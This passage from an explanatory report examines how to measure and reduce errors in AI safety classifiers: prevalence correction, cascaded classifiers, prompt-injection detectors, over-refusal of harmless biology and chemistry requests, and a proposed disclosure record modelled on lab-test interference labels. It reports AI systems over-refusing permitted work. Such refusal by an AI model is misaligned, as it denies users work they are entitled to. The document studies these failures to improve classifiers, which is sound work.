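2. Estimate sensitivity and specificity within each group.
3. Apply the Rogan–Gladen estimator to each group's own flag rate.
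4. Average the results, weighting each group by its current share of traffic.

In the month before exams, a million requests include 30,000 about homework, of which the classifier flags 20%. With a specificity of 80% for that group, the estimated prevalence in it is zero. The other 970,000 requests have a flag rate of 0.0598% and a specificity of 99.95%, which gives 0.0103%. The weighted average is

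0.03 × 0% + 0.97 × 0.0103% = 0.01%

which is the true prevalence. Homework can now grow or shrink without affecting the result, as long as the error rates within each group stay the same.

The company can't define the groups by whether a request is harmless, because it doesn't know that in advance. The homework group has to include any hazardous request that looks like homework, and the classifier's sensitivity to those may differ from its sensitivity to other hazardous requests. The company also has to find the interferent first, for example with matched pairs. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that automatically searches for groups with systematic errors when an LLM judge compares two answers. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, whose errors are harder to estimate.

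The larger obstacle is the number of labels needed. To estimate the prevalence before exams to within 0.01 percentage points, the company would need about 580,000 labelled harmless requests, even with the best split between the two groups. At 30 seconds each, labelling them would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. The margin of error would still be as large as the prevalence. Without grouping, the company would need about 2.8 million labels.

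When the classifier flags few requests, it is much cheaper to read the flags. The definitions of precision and sensitivity imply that

prevalence = flag rate × precision ÷ sensitivity

Before exams, the classifier would raise about 6,580 flags per million requests, which one person could read in about 55 hours. They would find 95 hazards, and dividing by the classifier's 95% sensitivity gives an estimate of 100 per million. Specificity does not appear in this formula, so the amount of homework no longer affects the estimate. Labelling mistakes still inflate it. If the reader mistook one in 200 false alarms for a hazard, the count would rise from 95 to about 127.

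This method depends on knowing the classifier's sensitivity. If the sensitivity were 36%, as it was for IBM's self-harm detector on chatbot logs, the same 95 hazards would imply a true rate of about 264 per million. To check the sensitivity, the company has to look for hazards among the unflagged requests, which takes the most work.

Pinterest reduces the work by sampling posts with many views and high risk scores more often, then giving those posts less weight in the estimate to compensate. Across three policies, this increased the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The risk scores affect only how likely a post is to be sampled, so poor scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

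### When no correction is usable

The Rogan–Gladen estimator fails completely if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the classifier then flags harmless and hazardous inputs at the same rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists a judge better than random guessing as a condition for using the estimator. A classifier only slightly better than random guessing meets this condition, but its J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) is too low for a stable estimate. Fiedler cites epidemiology work from 2003 showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw flag rate.

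A flag rate near zero is also weak evidence that hazards are rare if the classifier misses most of them, as Zhang and colleagues point out about the judge of their coffee chatbot.

Very small calibration sets cause similar problems. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the estimator to correct the measured rate at which language models recommended items that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate is a sign that the error rates are wrong or too uncertain. The interval from Lee and colleagues cuts off values below zero, so it's worth also reporting the estimate before it is cut off.

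With somewhat more labels, the corrected estimate may be a possible value but too imprecise to be informative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 labelled cases for each of the two conditions it compared, and the interval for the corrected difference included zero. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval, but it wouldn't have shown that error rates from the labelled cases also applied to the unlabelled ones. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) keeps the uncorrected scores as its main results and uses the corrected ones only to show where the calibration fails.

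Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected figure as well. They apply the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between the language model's labels and human ones approaches the smallest change they want to detect. The first condition is hard to check for rare violations. At a measured prevalence of 0.1%, the limit is a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this limit requires about 30,000 harmless posts with no false alarms.

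When the error rates are too uncertain, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the method with the most favourable result. If the classifier that flags 2% of requests has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity between 98.5% and 99%, the company could report that between 0.6% and 1.3% of requests are hazardous.

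## Reducing errors in individual decisions

A company that estimates that 600 of last month's 1,000 flags were false alarms still doesn't know which 600. To help the people who sent those requests, it has to change how the classifier decides or what happens after a flag. Most of the available remedies reduce one kind of error at some risk of increasing the other:

| Remedy | What it changes | Error it reduces | Error it can increase |
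|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on hard harmless examples | The classifier | False alarms | Missed hazards that resemble the new examples |
| Recalibrating scores | The probability a score stands for | Either, depending on the threshold | The other one |
| Different thresholds for different contexts | The threshold for some users or products | False alarms where hazards are rare, misses where they are common | The opposite error in each context |
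| A second, stronger classifier | Which flags count | False alarms | Missed hazards |
| More conversational context | The input | Either | Either |
| Fallback | The consequence of a flag | Neither, but false alarms do less harm | False alarms, if the developer then flags more |
| Verified access | The boundary for approved users | False alarms | Missed hazards from approved accounts |
| Human review and appeal | The final decision | Mostly false alarms | Missed hazards that a reviewer releases |

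### Retraining on hard harmless examples

A hard harmless example is one that a classifier is likely to flag by mistake, such as a question about killing a computer process. Dixon and colleagues retrained their toxicity classifier on harmless text containing group names, and Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier combined new training data with narrower rules. Training on hard harmless examples may teach a classifier to ignore a word that also helps it recognise real hazards.

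Li and Liu added 1,000 harmless examples to their detector's training data. This cut its false-alarm rate on NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing trigger words, from 36% to 13%, while the share of attacks it caught went from 76.0% to 77.4%. They had to retrain the detector from scratch to get this result, because further training of the existing detector only lowered the false-alarm rate to 32%.

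A newer experiment found a small loss in attack detection. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a simple detector on two collections of attacks, and it flagged 65.2% of NotInject. When they added NotInject sentences to the training data, it flagged only 0.6%, but its F1 score on BIPIA, one of the attack collections, fell from 0.770 to 0.730. Over 99% of BIPIA consists of attacks, so if the test portion has the same mix, the detector caught about 63% of attacks before the change and about 58% after.

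Raising the threshold was much worse. When Hashmi and colleagues used the threshold alone to reduce false alarms on NotInject to about 5%, the detector caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks, because some harmless sentences scored as high as the attacks. The 0.6% is probably optimistic, though, since the added training sentences came from the same collection as the test.

Some developers write hard examples in pairs from the start. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model from Astroware AI. For each narrow category of harmful request, its training data includes harmless requests on the same topic with similar vocabulary. Astroware reports that the smaller version averaged a 4.3% false-alarm rate and a 9.5% miss rate across seven public tests. These averages don't isolate the effect of the pairs, because the model also differs from its competitors in its policy and amount of training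 data. *SafetyPairs* (2025) tests the idea more directly on images, and reports that matched pairs improved classifiers trained on only 2 to 32 images per class.

The proportion of harmless examples in the training data also matters. *TWGuard* (2026) compares training mixes for a guard model adapted to local language use. The model trained on the mix closest to real data produced about a fifth as many false positives as with one balanced mix and about a ninth as many as with another, while precision and recall stayed high. Raising the threshold may achieve part of the same gain, since a classifier trained on fewer hazardous examples tends to give lower scores.

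Hard examples also have to be harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who built Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, used a language model to generate attacks and similar "benign" requests. They left this material out of a later version because the benign requests were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisier. In preliminary experiments, they had more success with a feedback loop in which they found harmless topics that the classifier refused too often, added them to its written rules and retrained it.

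### Recalibrating scores

Retraining can change which inputs score higher than others. Recalibration usually keeps the order and changes only the numbers. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested a common method, temperature scaling, on six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. The method converts each score to log-odds and divides by a constant, T:

calibrated log-odds = raw log-odds ÷ T

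Setting T above 1 moves every score towards 50%. The best values of T for the six models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six were overconfident. With T at 9, a score of 99% becomes about 62%.

Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdicts, because a score above 50% stays above 50%. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of the harmless items, and OLMo 2 7B still missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models Hu ranked, even before scaling, so a well-calibrated model can still miss many harmful items.

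Recalibration affects decisions when the threshold is far from 50%. Suppose a developer applies the cost rule's threshold of 0.1% to the raw scores of a model whose best T is 9. A raw score of 0.1% corresponds to a calibrated probability of about 32%, so the classifier would pass inputs with a 20% chance of being hazardous. Using calibrated scores instead would catch many of those hazards but also raise many more false alarms. Half the items in Hu's tests were harmful, so a developer would still have to correct the scores for traffic where hazards are rarer.

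Hu also tested four guard models. Their average calibration error was 0.13 on data sets with no documented overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. The guard models also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Many of ShieldGemma's misses are coverage gaps, since its policy includes only four types of harm.

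### Thresholds for different contexts

The best trade-off between the two errors depends on where a company uses the classifier. Hu compares models by their expected cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the prevalence of harmful content and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. OLMo has a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B has rates of 18.6% and 8.7%. If 5% of content is harmful and both errors are equally bad, OLMo's weighted error is 0.12 and Qwen's is 0.18. If a miss is ten times as bad, OLMo's rises to 0.36 and Qwen's to 0.22. At this prevalence, Qwen becomes the better choice once a miss is about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

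A developer with a single classifier can make a similar adjustment by moving its threshold. Suppose a toxicology question gets a score that is 200 times as common among hazardous requests as among harmless ones. On a public chatbot where one request in 10,000 is hazardous, the question has about a 2% chance of being hazardous. On a hospital's internal system, where the figure might be one in a million, the chance is about 0.02%. If the relative harm of misses and false alarms justifies flagging anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being hazardous, the classifier should flag the question on the public chatbot and pass it in the hospital.

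The hospital's staff get fewer false alarms, but a poisoner who works there is also more likely to get an answer. The developer therefore needs evidence of the context, such as a login issued by the hospital, which is harder to fake than a sentence in the request.

### A second classifier

A second classifier can check the first one's flags before anyone sees a refusal. Suppose the first stage flags 5% of harmless inputs and the second wrongly confirms 1% of those. The overall false-alarm rate is

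5% × 1% = 0.05%

If the first stage catches 98% of hazards and the second confirms 95% of those, the overall sensitivity is

98% × 95% = 93.1%

In a million requests with 100 hazards, the first stage would pass on about 50,000 harmless requests and 98 hazards. The second stage would flag about 500 of those harmless requests and 93 of the hazards. It would remove 99% of the first stage's false alarms but lose about five of the hazards the first stage caught.

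Both products are correct if the developer measured the second classifier on inputs the first one had flagged. If the 1% and the 95% come from ordinary test sets instead, multiplying is correct only if the two classifiers make errors independently.

The two classifiers' false alarms are unlikely to be independent, and assuming that they are can greatly underestimate the overall false-alarm rate. A harmless toxicology question that triggers one classifier will often trigger the other. If the second classifier flags 1% of harmless inputs, and all of those are among the 5% that the first flags, the overall false-alarm rate is 1%, which is 20 times the 0.05% calculated by assuming independence.

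Sensitivity hardly depends on the assumption in this example. Suppose the second classifier would catch 95% of all hazards. The system then catches 95% if the second classifier would miss every hazard that the first one misses, and 93% if no hazard would escape both.

Cunningham and colleagues found that different kinds of classifier make more independent errors. On attempted attacks, a probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They don't report this comparison for harmless requests, where it would be more relevant to false alarms. They report that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

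Their paper compares four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The costs are relative to the first system:

| System | Computing cost | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
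| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The main advantage of the last system is that it uses little compute. Its probe adds almost none because it reuses numbers the chatbot already computed, whereas the small classifier in the third system accounted for about 77% of that system's compute. The third system uses 5.4 times less compute than the second, partly because it has two stages and partly because it uses an updated version of the larger classifier, which accounts for a threefold reduction by itself.

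In the last system, the probe sent 5.5% of all traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The second stage therefore confirmed about one in 110 escalations, close to the rate in the worked example. Both percentages include any real hazards.

### What 0.38% and 0.05% measure

Anthropic's first classifiers raised many more false alarms than its newest system. The prototype described by Sharma and colleagues refused about 44% of traffic. A revised version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest system adds about 1% to computation, and describes the change in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop.

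Those two refusal figures measure different things. The 0.38 is an increase over a chatbot without classifiers, equal to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic said in its original announcement that the increase wasn't statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the newer system flagged during a month of live traffic in December 2025. The two systems also had different policies and protected different chatbots.

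Counting queries instead of conversations also makes the newer figure look smaller. If every conversation had ten queries and the flags were independent, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 0.5% of conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compare both generations on the same measure and report that the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on "harmless queries", but the paper describes it as a rate on production traffic, which can include hazardous requests. If 0.01% of the queries were hazardous and the system caught 93% of them, those correct flags would make up nearly a fifth of the 0.05%, and the false-alarm rate would be about 0.04%.

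Measuring false alarms by the rise in refusals can also undercount them, because the chatbot refuses some harmless requests by itself. If a classifier wrongly flags one of those, the total number of refusals stays the same. In a test by Sharma and colleagues on 1,000 ordinary chemistry requests, the chatbot refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The 3.4% excludes any false alarms on requests the chatbot had already refused.

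The 3.4% is also about nine times the rise on general traffic, so chemists would have noticed these classifiers much more than other users would. The false-alarm rate was 1.5% on questions from one chemistry exam and 26% on questions from a harder, graduate-level one. When Sharma and colleagues held the attack detection rate constant, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on both exams, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry.

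### More context from the conversation

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can raise fewer false alarms and miss fewer hazards. For example, a question about a fatal dose of paracetamol looks less alarming after several messages about a hospital's overdose protocol, and more alarming after messages about a hated relative.

The second system in the cost comparison reads the chatbot's replies together with the user's messages. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but this system's refusal rate was about half that of the separate classifiers. It also used a larger model to check the replies and protected a different chatbot, so the extra context may explain only part of the improvement.

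Context can also cause errors. She et al. found that attached documents made guard models miss harmful questions, and Lek et al. found that guard models flagged harmless replies more often when the preceding prompt was unsafe. A developer should therefore test the classifier with the amount and kind of context it will receive in use.

### Fallback and verified access

When flagged questions fall back to an older model, someone asking about school chemistry may not notice the switch, but a research chemist whose questions trigger the classifier a quarter of the time regularly loses access to the model they are paying for. The older model may also answer a hazardous question that the classifier correctly flagged, so the developer has to test that model's answers to flagged hazardous questions as well as harmless ones.

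Verified access helps the research chemist more. In effect, a company such as Anthropic sets a different threshold for approved professionals' accounts. The extra risk comes from approved people who misuse their access and from anyone who steals an approved account.

The benefit of verification depends on who applies. If professionals account for 60% of false alarms and half of those come from people who get approval, verification can remove at most 30% of the total. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may have legitimate questions but no employer to vouch for them, so their questions would continue to trigger false alarms.

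### Human review and appeal

In the two-stage example, about 500 false alarms and 93 correct flags remain per million requests. One person could review them in about five hours, at 30 seconds each. A reviewer who judges 95% of both kinds correctly would release 475 harmless requests but also about five hazardous ones, which would lower overall sensitivity from 93% to 88%.

Appeals take less reviewer time because reviewers look only at the decisions that users dispute, but they correct fewer errors. If users appeal a tenth of the 500 false alarms, at least 450 will go uncorrected. The users who appeal are also unrepresentative, since a professional with a deadline is more likely to appeal than a pupil who can look up the answer elsewhere. Almost nobody will appeal a decision not to flag their input, so appeals do little to reduce missed hazards.

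The speed of appeals also matters, because a successful appeal the next day is of little use to someone who wanted a quick answer, though it can still restore a suspended account. Successful appeals can also supply harmless examples that are hard to classify for the next round of training.

To reduce missed hazards, reviewers have to see some inputs that the classifier did not flag. Hu simulated sending the half of the items on which a model was least confident to human reviewers. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on all items. OLMo's rate fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, because many of its errors were among its more confident verdicts. These figures exclude any mistakes by the reviewers. If a service received a million requests, reviewing half of them would take one person over two years, so a large service could review only a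 much smaller share.

### Rerunning both tests after a change

Li and Liu also tried a general method for discouraging shortcuts during training, and their results show why a developer should measure both errors after any change:

| Detector | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before either fix | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| General shortcut method | 13.3% | 65.5% |
| Retraining on hard harmless examples | 12.7% | 77.4% |

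A developer who reran only the harmless test would see almost no difference between the two fixes. But on the hazardous test, the general method raised the share of attacks the detector missed by over 10 percentage points.

The developer should run the same harmless and hazardous inputs through the old and new versions of the whole system, including the thresholds, fallback and review it will have in use. The harmless set should include some hard examples from a source that did not supply the training data. If the new version raises fewer false alarms but catches fewer hazards, the developer can adjust the new version's threshold until the false-alarm rates match and then compare sensitivity again, because a higher threshold on the old version might have done just as well.

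The hazardous set also has to be large enough to reveal a loss of sensitivity. Suppose the new version misses 12 of 400 hazards the old one caught, and catches 4 that the old one missed. Sensitivity has fallen by 2 percentage points, and the paired 95% interval for the fall runs from almost zero to nearly 4 points. With 100 hazards and the same proportions, the interval would include zero, and the developer could easily conclude that the change had not reduced sensitivity.

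## What a record of known non-target inputs should contain

A developer who has measured how a classifier reacts to Latin names can save others from repeating the work, but only if the record is detailed enough to use. Makers of laboratory tests already have to publish this kind of information. AI developers have a looser format, the model card, where they can include it but aren't specifically asked to.

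### One entry on a test label

The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation *Labeling for in vitro diagnostic products* (2022) requires the leaflet that comes with a diagnostic test to list known interfering substances. The leaflet must also give the test's intended use, its accuracy with a summary of the data, and the date of the last revision. The rule covers only substances the maker knows about, so a short list may mean that the test is reliable or that the maker didn't look very hard.

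A Siemens blood test for troponin, a protein that doctors measure to help diagnose heart attacks, has an unusually informative entry for biotin. Biotin is a vitamin found in supplements for hair, skin and nails. The test itself uses biotin to attach antibodies to beads, and ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, explains that extra biotin in a patient's sample competes for the same attachment points. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the test gives the results from samples to which Siemens added biotin:

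| Biotin added (ng/mL) | Change at low troponin (31–37 pg/mL) | Change at high troponin (992–1,176 pg/mL) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | −3% | −5% |
| 360 | −10% | −10% |
| 480 | −15% | −11% |
| 840 | −67% | −35% |
| 1,200 | −79% | −84% |

The test's overall cutoff is 60.4 pg/mL. With the largest amount of biotin, a sample containing 200 pg/mL of troponin would read about 30 to 40 pg/mL, so a patient having a heart attack could get a normal result.

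According to the label, healthy people who take 20 mg of biotin a day can have 355 ng/mL in their blood within an hour, which is about where the error reaches 10%. Siemens warns that people who take more than 20 mg a day should not use the test. It names patients with multiple sclerosis, some of whom take higher doses, and tells doctors to confirm that patients with kidney impairment take no biotin before using the test on them.

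The Siemens label also gives the highest biotin concentration tested, 1,200 ng/mL, which is just above the 1,160 ng/mL that a healthy person can reach after a single 300 mg dose. In *Testing for Biotin Interference in In Vitro Diagnostic Devices*, FDA (2020) recommends testing up to 3,500 ng/mL, three times the highest level it expects in patients. Oakes (2020) reported in *FDA finalizes biotin interfering testing guidance* that FDA kept this limit although companies had asked for a lower one. The label also lists 47 drugs that caused no significant interference, with the highest amount tested for each, so a laboratory can tell a drug that passed from one that Siemens did not test.

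Other entries on the same label are much weaker. Siemens warns that a high level of gamma globulin, a group of blood proteins, causes "anomalous results", but doesn't give the size or direction of the error. A missing number matters less if the advice is clear. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for a Roche testosterone test quotes a warning about a "strong interaction" with the steroid nandrolone. The label gives no figure, but it tells laboratories not to use samples from patients taking the drug.

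### What model cards ask for and what developers fill in

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a one- or two-page document to accompany a trained model. One of their two example cards covers a classifier for toxic comments. Several suggested sections would suit any safety classifier, including those on its version, its decision threshold, the uses it was not designed for, and its results for different groups of people. They include the version number partly so that readers can "associate known bugs to the correct model versions".

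Results by group show which users get more false alarms, but not why. A model card could show that a classifier flags biologists three times as often as other users without anyone realising that Latin names are the cause. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reporting results by technical attributes of the input, which could include Latin names. However, none of their prompts covers the effect of a single feature or a list of untested features.

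Many developers leave the relevant sections out altogether. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models:

| Section | All cards with the section | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Only 27% of the completed limitations sections discussed the model's own weaknesses, which is under 5% of all the cards. Among the most downloaded models, 89% of the completed limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for production use. The evaluation sections mostly gave one overall figure for a whole test set.

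Liang and colleagues collected the cards in October 2022, before most of today's guard models existed, so the percentages may be out of date. But some recent guard-model results have the same gap. For instance, the published XSTest scores for ARBITER and LR-Guard aren't broken down by question type. OpenAI's warning that a chatbot's refusal can trigger its moderation classifier is more specific, since it gives both the kind of input and the direction of the error. To plan for those flags, a developer would also need to know how often they occur and at what threshold.

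A member of Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each. Most of the work for a record of interferents would be in the testing rather than the writing.

### A proposed record

The format proposed here combines the label's treatment of interfering substances with the model card's version, threshold and groups. It also adds details a reader needs to judge a matched-pair test. Each interferent gets its own entry with 11 fields.

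The first field gives the classifier's version and threshold. Versions with similar names can differ greatly. Roche's older troponin test, "Elecsys Troponin T Gen 5 STAT", tolerated 20 ng/mL of biotin, while the newer "Elecsys Troponin T Gen 5" tolerates 1,500 ng/mL, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the newer version. The threshold matters because a rise in score from 1% to 4% changes the classification at a threshold of 2% but not at 50%.

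The second field gives the classifier's target and exclusions as written in the policy, because a policy change can turn a correct flag into a false alarm.

The record should next describe the kind of input, narrowly enough that another person could write new examples of it. "Scientific language" is too broad, because a classifier might react to the names of microbes but not to those of minerals. Recording only a single flagged question would be too narrow, since readers couldn't tell which part of it caused the flag.

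The fourth field describes how the developer made and labelled the examples. CLSI's interference guideline includes procedures for laboratories to check a manufacturer's claims, and a company that buys a classifier should be able to check the developer's claims in the same way. The description also helps readers spot possible weaknesses, such as sentences written by the same language model that produced the training data. The fifth field, sample size, should also include the number of examples that came from shared templates.

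Each entry should report the effect with a confidence interval and the two rates being compared. A rise of 6 percentage points more than triples the number of flags if the starting rate is 2.5%, but increases it by only 12% if the starting rate is 50%. The entry should also state how large an effect the developer had decided would matter. Roche, for example, set different limits for its testosterone test depending on how much testosterone a sample contained.

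The record has a separate field for the direction of the effect because the same non-target input can raise one system's result and lower another's. ADLM notes that biotin lowers results on tests designed like the troponin test but raises them on "competitive" tests, a type that includes Roche's testosterone test. Similarly, starting a reply with an apology made one LLM judge rate it as safer and another rate it as less safe.

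The field for affected users should list the people likely to send such inputs and estimate how common the inputs are. Siemens' warning is useful partly because a doctor can recognise a patient with multiple sclerosis more easily than a high level of biotin. The next field gives the advice or correction operators should use until the developer fixes the problem. It should not include tips on rewording requests, because they might work just as well for hazardous requests.

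The last two fields are the date and the kinds of input not yet tested. Some providers may update a classifier without changing its name, in which case the date is the only clue that a result is old. Without a list of untested inputs, a reader may assume that anything missing from the record does not affect the result. The developer should keep a separate list of features that had no important effect, with the number of examples tested, as Siemens did for its 47 drugs.

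### A completed entry

The table shows a completed record for the food company's matched-pair test of Latin names. The results, version, policy, dates and other details are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier and threshold | Biology classifier, version 2.1, which flags scores of 0.5 or higher |
| Target and exclusions | Requests for help producing, modifying or spreading dangerous microbes. Excludes questions about cooking, food production and food hygiene. Policy of 2 March 2026. |
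| Kind of input | Harmless English questions that contain the full Latin name of one food microbe |
| How the examples were made and labelled | Staff wrote each question separately, in one version with the common name and one with the Latin name. Two food scientists, who did not see the verdicts, judged every question harmless and the two versions equivalent. |
| Sample size | 400 pairs |
| Effect | 8.5% flagged with Latin names (34) and 2.5% with common names (10). The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 8.7. The company had decided that 2 points would matter. |
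| Direction | More false alarms. The Latin name added a flag in 28 pairs and removed one in 4. |
| Affected users | Cheesemakers, food scientists and students. About 1% of requests contain such a name, so the effect adds false alarms on about 0.06% of all requests. |
| Advice or correction | Have a person review these flags before restricting an account. When estimating misuse, treat requests with Latin names as a separate group. |
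| Date | Tested 14 April 2026. Retest by 14 July 2026, or after any change to the classifier, threshold or policy. |
| Not yet tested | Hazardous requests with Latin names; abbreviated or misspelt names; several names in one question; other languages |

A cheese wholesaler considering this classifier could use the entry to estimate how many harmless questions it would flag. If customers send 3,000 harmless questions with Latin names each month, the wholesaler should expect about 255 flags, around 180 more than with common names. The interval for the extra flags is about 100 to 260. The wholesaler could then decide whether it has enough staff to review the flagged questions. The estimate assumes that its customers' questions resemble the ones in the test.

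Suppose the company had written only that the classifier "may produce false positives". That warning gives the direction of the error but leaves the other ten fields empty. The wholesaler couldn't tell whether to expect two extra flags or 2,000, or which customers would get them. The warning is also true of practically every classifier, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them, and no later test could show that it was wrong. "May flag scientific terms" would be slightly better because it names a kind of input, but that kind is too broad to test.

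Of the untested inputs in the completed entry, hazardous requests with Latin names are the most urgent to test, because fixing the false alarms could make the classifier miss them.

### When an entry expires

Retraining has the widest effect because it can change any score. Roche's reformulation is the laboratory equivalent. It added an antibody that captures loose biotin and lengthened the link between the biotin and the test's own antibody, which raised the tolerated amount of biotin 75-fold. After retraining, the food company should treat the 6-point effect as unknown until it has rerun the 400 pairs. This takes only 800 queries, and the result is meaningful as long as nobody has added the pairs to the training data.

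Changing the threshold changes the verdicts but not the scores. If the company saved the score for each question, it can count the flags at the new threshold without rerunning the classifier. If it saved only the verdicts, it would have to retest every question.

If the company revises its policy, the old labels may be wrong. For example, if it forbade any question about *Clostridium botulinum*, even in a discussion of tinned food, the flags on those questions would be correct, and reviewers would have to remove the affected pairs and recalculate the effect. If the guard model receives the policy with each request, the new wording could also change its verdicts, so the company would need to rerun the pairs as well as relabel them.

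Changes in traffic are easier to overlook because the classifier, threshold and policy all stay the same. FDA's biotin guidance describes a similar case in laboratory testing. Test makers had checked for biotin interference at the blood level produced by a normal daily intake of 30 micrograms, which is under 1 ng/mL. Then some people began taking up to 300 milligrams a day, 10,000 times as much, and had levels above 1,000 ng/mL. The earlier results were still correct for the amounts tested, but they no longer covered the samples laboratories were receiving.

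Similarly, if the food company starts selling its chatbot to microbiology laboratories, Latin names might rise from 1% of requests to 30%. Even if the 6-point effect still held for questions like those in the test, the extra false alarms would rise from 0.06% of all requests to 1.8%. Microbiologists may also put several names in one question, which the company has not tested.

New interferents can turn up without any of these changes. Siemens Healthcare Diagnostics (2021) notified customers that biotin could lower the results of some of its IMMULITE tests, and that the instructions did not yet list this interference. A classifier's developer needs a way to add newly found inputs to the record between planned reviews, for instance when several users appeal similar flags. Planned reviews should also be fairly frequent. The interference guideline from CLSI (2018) is generally scheduled for review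 every five years, whereas Anthropic announced changes to the safeguards on its Fable 5 models in July, August, September and November 2026.

When a retest shows that a problem has gone away, the company should record the new result and keep the old one. Suppose that after retraining, the Latin name adds a flag in five pairs and removes a flag in four others. The difference is 0.25 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.2 to 1.7, entirely below the 2-point limit. Latin names can then move to the list of features with no important effect for version 2.2. Customers who haven't upgraded still need the entry for version 2.1, as does anyone comparing this year's flag counts with last year's. FDA's *Biotin Interference with Troponin Lab Tests* gives laboratories a similar record, listing 17 troponin tests whose makers have not addressed the problem, including the older Roche test, with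 each test's clearance number.

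## What developers and laws disclose, and the dispute over disclosure

None of the main public documents about current safety classifiers is as complete as the record proposed for the food company. Some omissions are probably oversights, but others are deliberate, because developers worry that a detailed account of a classifier's errors would help people evade it.

### Four documents compared

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a similar layout. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) opens the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Meta's model card (2024) describes Llama Guard 3, an open guard model that anyone can download and test.

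| Document | Target | Error rates | Known problem inputs | Test size | Reason for a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 system card | Four topics, briefly described | Flag rates on some benchmarks | A few, mostly among the benchmark results | Given for some tests | A notice in the apps, a category on the API |
| Fable 5.1 system card | Anthropic's published categories of cyber use | Charts of detection and block rates | Searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities | Given for attacks, not for harmless traffic | As for Fable 5 |
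| GPT-6 Astra safety overview | Harmful cyber actions, in general terms | Comparisons with the previous model, without rates | None | Given for one comparison | Not covered |
| Llama Guard 3 model card | 14 defined categories | F1 score and false-alarm rate | Categories that need current facts | Not given | A category code |

A developer's disclosure can be unclear even about what a classifier targets. The Fable 5 card states in one passage that the new classifiers trigger on topics related to biology and chemistry, and in another that they restrict "frontier research capabilities in biology". A doctor who read only the second passage would have expected to use Fable 5 normally. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

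The Fable 5 card also reports an over-refusal rate of 0.01% on the API, which is the share of harmless prompts that Fable 5 declined to engage with. This is easy to mistake for the classifiers' false-alarm rate. Anthropic ran the test with the classifiers and the fallback switched on, so a prompt that a classifier wrongly flagged and Opus 4.8 then answered presumably didn't count as a refusal. Fable 5.1 scored 0% on the same kind of test, but Anthropic ran that one without the production classifiers, so the result doesn't measure their errors.

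Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 coding tasks, is more informative. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished those trials. That rate is over four times the upper limit of 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave at launch, although a benchmark trial isn't the same as a user's session. The card doesn't list the interrupted tasks, so readers can't tell which interruptions were false alarms.

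On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the miss rate would be about 0.3% to 2.1%. But the attempts covered only 41 vulnerabilities, with ten attempts at each, so the uncertainty is larger.

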